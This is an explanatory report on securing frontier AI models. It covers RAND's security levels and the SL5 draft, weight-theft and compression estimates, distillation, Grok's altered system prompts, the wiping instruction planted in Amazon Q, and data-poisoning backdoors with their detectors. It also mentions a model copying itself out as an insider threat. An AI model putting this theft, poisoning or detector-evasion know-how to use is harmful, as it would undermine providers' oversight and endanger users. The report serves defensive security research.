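RAND's 2024 study started by identifying 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. The researchers included an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, or if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely. For a few methods used by states, they relied on several experts who knew of secret cases.

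The list runs from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Attackers can also exploit old flaws. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

The experts scored how likely each method was to succeed in a single operation, from 1 to 5, for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. RAND then generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it blocks. Eight methods were probably out of reach for amateurs, professional criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for the weaker attackers could have no defence against any of the eight.

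The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but disagreed about states and about methods such as side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions. RAND also warned against estimating a state's costs from market prices. A flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it in many operations at little extra cost.

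### The five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | A second login step; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption keys in a central system; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying; several people to approve sensitive actions; searches for hidden devices |
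| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | A hardware limit on outgoing data; confidential computing; no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; parts made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 mostly consists of good ordinary practice applied without gaps, but it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. From SL3 onwards, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. It therefore needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

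At SL4 the company also relies on hardware instead of software at the most critical points. An intruder who controls the software can alter a program that blocks large outgoing files, but cannot change a limit built into the hardware.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If engineers leave a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected test server, a thief can take that copy, so RAND wanted companies to gather all copies on a few monitored systems as early as SL2. Some experts went further and argued that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without reading its weights would ease the disagreement, because more people could work with the model without being able to copy it.

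### What the SL5 standard adds

RAND listed measures but left companies to work out how to build them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to work this out for the highest level in a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that also draws on about 100 security specialists from AI companies, data-centre operators and government. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

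The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many controls in the catalogue leave blanks for each organisation to fill. One, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions without specifying the actions. The overlay directs this control at work with the protected models and their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to come from the most strictly vetted group. A company that already uses the catalogue can see at once what SL5 would change. However, version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, spread over ten families of controls:

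- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply-chain risk
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

The design keeps the protected weights on groups of machines called "weight enclaves". Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the internet. Offices in other cities can join this network over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic.

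All this equipment stands in rooms modelled on those where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and the rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Racks in the enclaves need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, because a state could reconstruct information from the signals the equipment emits.

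Thiergart and colleagues also address tampering, which RAND's study of weights did not cover. They require outside data to be held in a separate area until software has screened it for attacks on AI models and a person has reviewed any suspicious items. They acknowledge that no existing detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They also treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to that threat for a later version.

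The long preparation time comes mainly from the buildings and chips. Builders have to plan the shielding before the walls go up, and adding it to a finished data centre would be slow and disruptive. Chip makers have to include security features before tapeout, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. A customer who requests them later has to wait for another generation of chips. An AI company that wants suitable chips in 2029 therefore has to negotiate with chip makers years earlier, before it knows whether its models will need SL5.

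### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can protect weights even if nobody notices the thief. Hardware at the edge of the enclave enforces a fixed limit, however much data the machines inside try to send.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). If outbound data is limited to 50 GB a day and the thief can use all of it, copying the file out takes 20 days. If the thief first compresses the file fourfold, it takes five days.

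Fifty gigabytes can hold more than eight billion English words, so an enclave that sends out only text could manage with far less. At 1 GB a day, the same theft would take 1,000 days, or 250 with the compressed file. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing traffic further by sending out summaries of results and removing the working notes a model writes before its answer.

Any data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives under guard. This would seriously hinder training one model across several data centres, which normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. The group concedes that such training may become infeasible and asks for ideas. The limit also doesn't protect know-how, which is compact enough to fit within it.

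Public services are harder to protect by limiting outgoing data. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. On their figures, the answers total about 3 TB a day, nearly as much as the 3.6 TB they assume for the model. A limit on the service's total output would therefore give little protection against a thief who could use all the traffic. Limits on each machine would help more, since each sends only a small share of the answers. The provider can also check that everything leaving is a properly formed answer, which forces the thief to hide the weights inside answers and makes the theft much slower.

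The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The calculations above suggest that each side could be right about a different system, since a research enclave can operate under a low limit much more easily than a service with millions of users.

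### How small a stolen model can be

A company that compresses a model for its own use wants the smaller version to run quickly, but a thief only has to get the file out and can then unpack it and repair the damage with more training. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-1.5B, a small published model with 1.5 billion parameters, to test how much this freedom helps. They replaced groups of parameters with similar groups from a short list, so that the file mostly stores positions in that list. They then retrained the unpacked model on one billion tokens, about a seven-thousandth of the text used for its original training.

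The original model answered 56.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing yields about 25%. After compression and retraining, it scored 55.5% at 2.03 bits per parameter, 54.9% at 1.15 bits and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. The paper calls the 1.15-bit result 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold compared with the usual 16 bits per parameter.

A larger, seven-billion-parameter model lost more, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues had retrained it on only 50 million tokens, and this shorter retraining may explain much of the loss. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model ten times larger, could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. That figure depends on how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals. Without full tests of the decompressed model, it is unclear how well it would answer questions.

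Applied to the imaginary model with one trillion parameters, these results give the following times:

| Bits per parameter | File size | At 50 GB a day | At 1 GB a day | Evidence that the copy would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no compression) | 1 TB | 20 days | 1,000 days | It is the original |
| 2 | 250 GB | 5 days | 250 days | The small model lost 1 point |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 3 days | 144 days | The small model lost 1.6 points |
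| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 6 hours | 12.5 days | No full test |

A provider that bases its limit on the uncompressed file size may therefore overestimate the time it has by a factor of seven, even if it ignores the untested 160-fold figure. The small model's results may not apply to a frontier model, but a cautious provider would assume they do.

Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft from a public service. They assumed the thief had already broken into the server, controlled 200,000 user accounts and could hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts received. If each user receives ten pages of text and one picture a day, about 31 GB of stolen data could leave daily, and the 3.6 TB model would take 118 days to steal. With 32-fold compression, it would take less than four days. However, that much compression leaves only half a bit per parameter, and the small model had already lost eight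 points at slightly more than half a bit.

The thief's chance of success also depends on detection. If the provider has a probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief has a (1 − *p*)^*T* chance of going unnoticed for *T* days. The paper assumes a *p* of 0.1%, at which even the 118-day theft would succeed almost nine times out of ten. If monitoring raised *p* to 5%, that theft would succeed only about once in 400 attempts, but the four-day theft would still succeed about four times out of five. Good monitoring is therefore much more valuable when combined with a low limit, which gives the provider time to notice the theft.

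The paper tests three defences that change the model itself. The first is additional training, which made the weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. But the researchers found a mathematical way to undo much of the rearrangement. They quickly recovered useful weights from one layer of a model, though recovering a whole model was much harder.

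The third is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute on one chip, and the researchers could still read the full record after further training. They recommend it because it takes little compute and is robust, but they did not test it against attempts to remove it. A watermark can help a company prove that a model is stolen and find the server it came from, provided the company can examine the thief's copy of the weights. It can't prevent the theft.

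### Confidential computing

A provider can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit over a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate an answer. An intruder who controls the computer around the chip might copy them while they are decrypted. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a part of memory that the rest of the computer cannot read.

Before the chip can decrypt the weights, it must prove that it is genuine and runs approved software, a step called attestation. The chip signs a description of its software with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The owner's system releases the decryption key only after checking the signature. If an intruder has changed the chip's software, the description no longer matches the approved version and the weights stay encrypted.

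The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step in protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for regular use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on a separate processor in the host computer, so a flaw in that processor could undermine it. Vendors also do not claim that their commercial products resist physical attacks, which a state might attempt with the help of someone in the data centre.

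An intruder who can't read a chip's protected memory may still be able to tell the chip which operations to perform. Even if each operation is permitted, a particular sequence of them could leak data. Two proposed solutions are to have the chip accept only approved sequences, or to combine operations into fixed blocks that engineers have checked in advance. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether either is feasible for work such as training and research on a model's inner workings.

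Confidential computing also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who can alter the chip during production could install a way around the protection. Providers must still limit outgoing data, since the approved software has to send out answers.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker. The measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration were the most controversial.

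Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. They do not claim that a company could meet SL5 today. If nobody plans the buildings and chips now, a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model in 2028 will be unable to put this protection in place quickly. There is a good case for preparing early even if SL5 proves unreachable, because shielded buildings and better chips are also useful at SL4. RAND likewise advises companies to start early on measures that take years, though it recommends completing one level before investing heavily in the next.

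Six months may still be too slow. Bengio and colleagues estimate that closed models lead downloadable ones by less than a year. If so, a company that waited for a dangerous result before activating SL5 would leave the model with weaker protection for much of the time when its theft would matter most.

Thiergart and colleagues respond to the objection that SL5 would slow research too much by noting that the strictest rules apply only inside the enclaves, where machines have direct access to the weights. On the separate, wider research network, researchers can test ideas quickly, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments with code that no person has fully reviewed. This should remove some of the delay, but researchers who study or retrain the protected model would still face the restrictions every day.

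The design best suits the kind of company Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, one that is close to automating AI research and would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. An isolated network cannot serve the public, so even Anthropic's limited release of Mythos to about 40 companies would have had to take place outside it. RAND made an exception to complete isolation for models in public use, and called for research into specialised hardware to protect them. For now, SL5 is therefore mainly a way to protect a model before release, and companies under pressure to sell have a reason to keep that period short.

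The plan is weakest against insiders. Private companies can't investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely they monitor staff. Under the draft, a company's own security officers would also certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list these as open questions and say that government involvement may be necessary. For now, the two-person rule and the limit on outgoing data provide partial protection, because an employee recruited by a foreign state would need an accomplice and a good deal of time.

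### Copying a model through its answers

RAND's list of 38 attacks also includes distillation, which needs only a model's answers. At SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many requests each account can make.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a per-account limit would have to be very low to stop such a campaign. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies.

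In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six firms based in China had distilled OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of Chinese AI's apparent progress was based on abilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms were helping to supply data for training Chinese models, which suggests that American companies do not oppose all of this transfer.

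It is difficult to tell how much the copying helped. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 1,000 words each, they would contain 150 million words. Modern models are trained on trillions, so the exchanges could not have given DeepSeek's models their general knowledge. But a few excellent examples can teach a model a particular skill late in its training, so the number of exchanges may understate their value. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform much worse than the originals, whereas someone who steals the weights has the original.

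Many providers hide most of a model's reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer, partly because a rival could learn more from it than from the answer alone. In October 2026, the security company Xint described a flaw in how OpenAI condenses long conversations. According to Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, the flaw let researchers transfer reasoning between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

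Whether distillation is theft depends partly on how a company obtained the model's answers. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, providers tolerate distillation for training smaller, less advanced models but forbid using it to replicate a leading model without permission. A customer who breaks this rule violates a contract, but one who also uses false identities or stolen access keys commits a more obvious wrong, whatever they do with the answers.

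Some members of the US Congress want to treat the improper copying of American models more severely. A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that do this and consider sanctions against them. A report by the House committee on China recommends treating the practice as industrial espionage and referring cases for prosecution. Supporters can argue that a rival who copies a model's abilities avoids much of the cost of developing them, and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

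Critics can reply that someone who buys a provider's answers has not taken a secret file, and that companies in other industries commonly learn from competitors' products. American AI companies also trained their models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens the claim that all unauthorised learning from someone else's text is theft, though it doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts.

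Calling distillation theft also obscures a practical difference. Someone who steals weights can run the model without contacting the provider again, whereas a company that distils a model has to keep sending requests, which gives the provider a chance to detect it and close the accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information for this purpose, and both the bill and the committee's report encourage a government-supported centre where more companies could do the same.

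## Tampering with a deployed model: Grok's changed instructions and poisoned training data

Tampering with a deployed model affects its users directly, whereas stealing or distilling a model leaves the original and its answers unchanged. In 2025, somebody twice rewrote the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok without permission, and a hacker added destructive commands to Q, Amazon's coding assistant. None of these changes required access to model weights.

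### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions. The line instructed Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

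Users caught the change because xAI let them read the prompt. It would have been much harder to spot from Grok's answers, since readers can't see which sources a chatbot has left out.

The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on Musk's social network X, according to xAI's statement in Neowin. Grok began to answer unrelated posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that white people there are the victims of an extermination campaign. The replies continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies, IT-Online reported. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people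 died in the Holocaust, and xAI did not say at the time whether the same change was responsible, according to The Decoder (2025).

Babuschkin said one employee could change the prompt alone in February. By May xAI had a review process, but whoever edited the prompt got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person or explain how the review had failed.

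xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Anthropic had been publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, although Neowin called xAI the first frontier AI company to make such prompts public.

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders find a bad instruction after it has taken effect, as they did in February, but it can't prevent the change. It also works only if the published text is what the model receives. A review requirement can prevent a change, but xAI's failed to do so in May. The software has to enforce the requirement by rejecting any prompt without a recorded approval, whoever submits it. Monitoring, the last resort, can shorten an incident like the one in May, but it would probably have missed the February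 change because Grok's answers looked normal.

Outsiders also cannot verify xAI's claim that the changes were unauthorised. The February change protected the reputation of the company's owner, Elon Musk, and Platformer notes long-standing questions about whether he or his lieutenants had interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons, though it also notes that Grok often contradicted his opinions. A published prompt shows only what changed, but an outside auditor could settle such questions by reading a log of who made and approved each change.

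### The July episode was xAI's own update

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed its own update rather than an unauthorised change. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated code that feeds the Grok account on X, which accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

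xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. Willison (2025) quotes the three passages they blamed. One contained the line "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these passages had made Grok continue other users' hate speech in the same thread when it should have refused. None of them called for antisemitism, so a reviewer could have read all three without expecting it.

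xAI had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose shortly before, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July. That line is not among the three xAI blamed.

If xAI's account is right, the July episode was a faulty release, whereas the changes in February and May were tampering. A company can prevent tampering by controlling who may edit a prompt, but this won't stop an authorised employee from releasing a harmful update by mistake. To catch such a mistake, the company has to test how the model behaves before the update reaches users.

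The July incident also tested the monitoring xAI had promised in May. xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate immediately, but the account stayed online until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later. Publishing the prompts may not have helped either, because the old lines came in through other code. xAI removed that code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

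This episode had the clearest effects abroad. According to Maginative, Poland reported Grok's offensive comments about Polish politicians to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after Grok insulted President Erdoğan. In the United States, the Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July, six days after the company switched the account off. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, reportedly dropped a planned deal with xAI because of the episode but signed one in September. Outsiders can't easily measure any loss of users, because X shows Grok's replies to people who never chose to use it.

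### Amazon Q and the software around the model

On 13 July 2025, a hacker added code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that can run commands on a programmer's computer. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the code would start Q and give it a written instruction to clean the computer "to a near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources. SC Media put the extension's total installations at more than 964,000.

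The extension is open source, so anyone can propose a change to it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, ran an automated system that built and tested these proposals, with a token for the code repository in the machine's memory as it ran. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the hacker extracted this token through his own proposal, and the token had permission to change the code when it should not have. The next release then automatically included the hacker's code.

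Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub records to trace what happened next. The added code took effect only when Amazon built a version for customers, so it did nothing in tests. Amazon released the version containing the code, 1.84.0, on 17 July at 20:29 UTC and a clean one on 19 July at 03:58. That is about 31 and a half hours, less than the two days given in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025). Three people reviewed the change that removed the code, which was unusual for this project.

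AWS found that a syntax error in the code kept the commands from running, and a spokesperson told Lazzaro that the incident had affected no customer resources. The hacker told 404 Media that the defect was deliberate and meant to expose Amazon's "security theater". Amazon's own controls did not stop the code before release, so if the hacker's account is true, customers were safe because the hacker chose not to harm them.

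AWS was late to tell customers about the malicious code in its AI coding tool. It released a clean version on 19 July but did not post a notice until the evening of 23 July, the same day 404 Media published its story. SC Media quotes an early wording of the notice, in which AWS said somebody had "attempted" a possibly unapproved change. In its 25 July update, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code had reached customers. McLaughlin criticised the delay in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*. AWS told customers to remove version 1.84.0 even though the malicious code could not run, and they could have used that advice on 19 July.

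AWS advised other companies not to build proposals from strangers automatically and to remove any write permission that a token does not need. Its own repairs were incomplete, and in late August the security firm Wiz reported a related weakness in how AWS decided whose proposals its system would build, according to TechRadar's *Critical AWS supply chain vulnerability*. AWS (2026) reported that it fixed this too, checked its other open-source projects and found no sign that anyone else had used the weakness.

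The more a model can do on its own, the more damage someone can cause by changing a few lines of its instructions. Grok's altered prompt produced offensive or misleading text, which people could read and reject. The instruction in Amazon Q was written for an agent with access to files and cloud accounts, and a working version could have deleted a company's data before anyone read the agent's output.

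### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Someone at xAI or Amazon could open the altered file and read it. Data poisoning leaves no such text in the finished model, because the effect of the planted documents is spread across billions of numerical parameters. A backdoor created this way stays hidden until someone enters the trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, so larger models, which train on more text, would take more poisoned documents to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter.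 For some of the smaller sizes, they also trained models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. To measure success, the researchers calculated the text's perplexity, which rises as the text becomes less predictable. They considered the backdoor to be working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the keyword. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of all four sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

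Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. It is much more plausible that an attacker could write 250 web pages than control a thousandth of a model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also tried a more dangerous behaviour, getting a model to answer harmful requests that contain the trigger, when it would otherwise refuse them. To do this, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the number of clean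 examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

### Why a dangerous backdoor may be harder

The figure of 250 documents applies only to the gibberish backdoor. Anthropic describes gibberish as "low-stakes" behaviour and notes that earlier research found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safeguards. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. To insert a subtle flaw only into banking software, for instance, a model would have to learn to recognise banking software as well as produce the flaw, and nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for that.

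The largest model in the experiment was also much smaller than a frontier model. A model with one trillion parameters would be 77 times its size. The pattern held across a 20-fold range of sizes, so it could plausibly continue in larger models, but the researchers do not claim that it does.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this had always been the main obstacle, because an attacker who was sure of getting even one web page into the data could simply make the page longer. Providers filter what they collect and discard much of it. But Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used public dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough in the largest model. To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker could get a job with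 a contractor that supplies frontier providers, such as Mercor.

Finally, the backdoor has to survive the rest of the training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive, but they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports planting a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 2% of the examples in which a model refuses a request. The trigger then worked more than 90% of the time, but further training on clean human preferences switched the backdoor off.

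*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poison introduced earlier, in the general text a model is first trained on. The experiment trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoors survived all three later stages of clean training, one of which also used preferences. This weakens the hope that a provider's normal training will remove the effects of poisoned web data. But the models were even smaller than most of those in the 2025 experiment, and a frontier provider's later training is much more extensive.

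### Finding a backdoor

Some detectors look for backdoors in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that scores how fine-tuning changed a model and flags the model if its score exceeds the highest score from a set of clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the study. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. After a correction for such differences, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

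Six clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 39%, all six would pass without an alarm about one time in 20. The detector also gave less decisive results on models other than the one its developers built it on. On Qwen, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, and that threshold came from a single clean model. Because the method measures what fine-tuning changed, it also seems unsuited to detecting a backdoor that existed before fine-tuning.

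Other detectors try to extract the trigger from the model. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It has the model generate text freely, looks for phrases that recur and tests them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

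But a trigger does not have to be a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with Harry Potter. The test covered only the first step of Microsoft's scanner, but the later steps have little to analyze if the model rarely produces relevant text.

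An outsider who cannot see a model's weights can only send requests and read the answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding each answer back to the model as the next request. Across six models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same request. With clean models, it raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 rounds, while repeating the same request raised none in 1,200.

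These rates are for a single round, and a tester can run many. If each round had the same chance, independent of the others, 100 rounds would find a trigger 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean model about 16% of the time. But the chance varied widely between models. Feeding answers back found triggers in 7% of rounds with Qwen-3, while neither method found any in another model. More rounds may not help with a model like that, and the tester can't know in advance whether they have one.

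A provider can also look for signs of a backdoor while the model is running. Many services speed up their answers by having a small model draft the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors the acceptance rate, which drops when a trigger makes the large model behave in ways the small one doesn't predict. In the main experiments, where the backdoors almost always worked, the method missed at most 0.3% of requests with a trigger. False alarms came mainly from short answers, where the rate is sometimes low by chance. The method can fail completely if the small model has learned the same backdoor, because the large model then still accepts its drafts. This could happen if a provider trains both models on the same poisoned data.

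*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several detectors by how likely each is to give a request containing a trigger a higher suspicion score than a clean request. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. All the detectors scored above 0.94 when the trigger was simple and there were enough training examples. When the trigger depended on context, two common detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method remained almost perfect. This difference matters because an attacker who can choose the trigger will choose one that the known detectors miss.

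A detector in daily use needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and ten of them contain a trigger. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 100,000 alarms, of which one in 10,000 would be real. The operator could not shut the model down at every alarm, but it could send flagged requests to a different model or prevent the model from running commands in response to them. False alarms are easier to handle before a release, when a company tests only one model and can spend weeks on a suspicious result.

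### What signatures, checksums and records can prove

A checksum reveals whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also ties the file to its signer. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the checksum, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the code. If a provider signs its weights after training and its servers check the signature whenever they load the file, an intruder cannot swap in altered weights without also obtaining the secret key.

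A signature check proves that the file has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the model was sound at that time. If 250 poisoned documents have already given the model a backdoor, the provider signs the backdoored model and every later check succeeds. Similarly, according to CyberInsider, the bad version of Amazon's Q extension went out as a signed release, so a customer who checked the signature would have confirmed that the file came from Amazon. AWS later published the checksum of that version, 1.84.0, so customers could identify and delete it.

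A provider can also record where each training document came from and when, along with its checksum. If researchers later discover that someone has planted text on a particular website, the provider can find out which of its models trained on that text and exclude it from future training. Even an accurate record cannot prove that a document is harmless, because poisoned text can come from a reputable source such as Wikipedia.

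Proving that the record is complete is also difficult. A sceptic can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the published source code and comparing checksums. But repeating a training run can cost tens of millions of dollars, and it usually produces slightly different numbers because of small differences in how thousands of chips divide the work. An auditor therefore has to rely on logs made during training and protected against later changes.

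The SL5 draft requires two-person approval for work with the most sensitive models. The same rule could cover system prompts, which are short enough to read in full. Under that rule, the employee who, by xAI's account, acted alone in February would have had to convince a colleague. But a colleague can agree to a change without understanding its consequences, and reviewers who approve dozens of changes a day tend to stop reading carefully.

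| Measure | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Poisoned web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and checksum | Stops the edit if servers load only signed prompts | No help, because the update was xAI's own | No help, because Amazon's system released the file | No help, because the poison is there before signing |
| Record of origins | Shows who edited the prompt | Can show where the old lines came from | Shows which change added the commands | Helps find and remove text from a suspect source |
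| Two-person approval | Stops the edit if nobody can bypass it | Helps only if the reviewer foresees the effect | Stops the code if every release needs approval | Little help, because nobody can read that much text |

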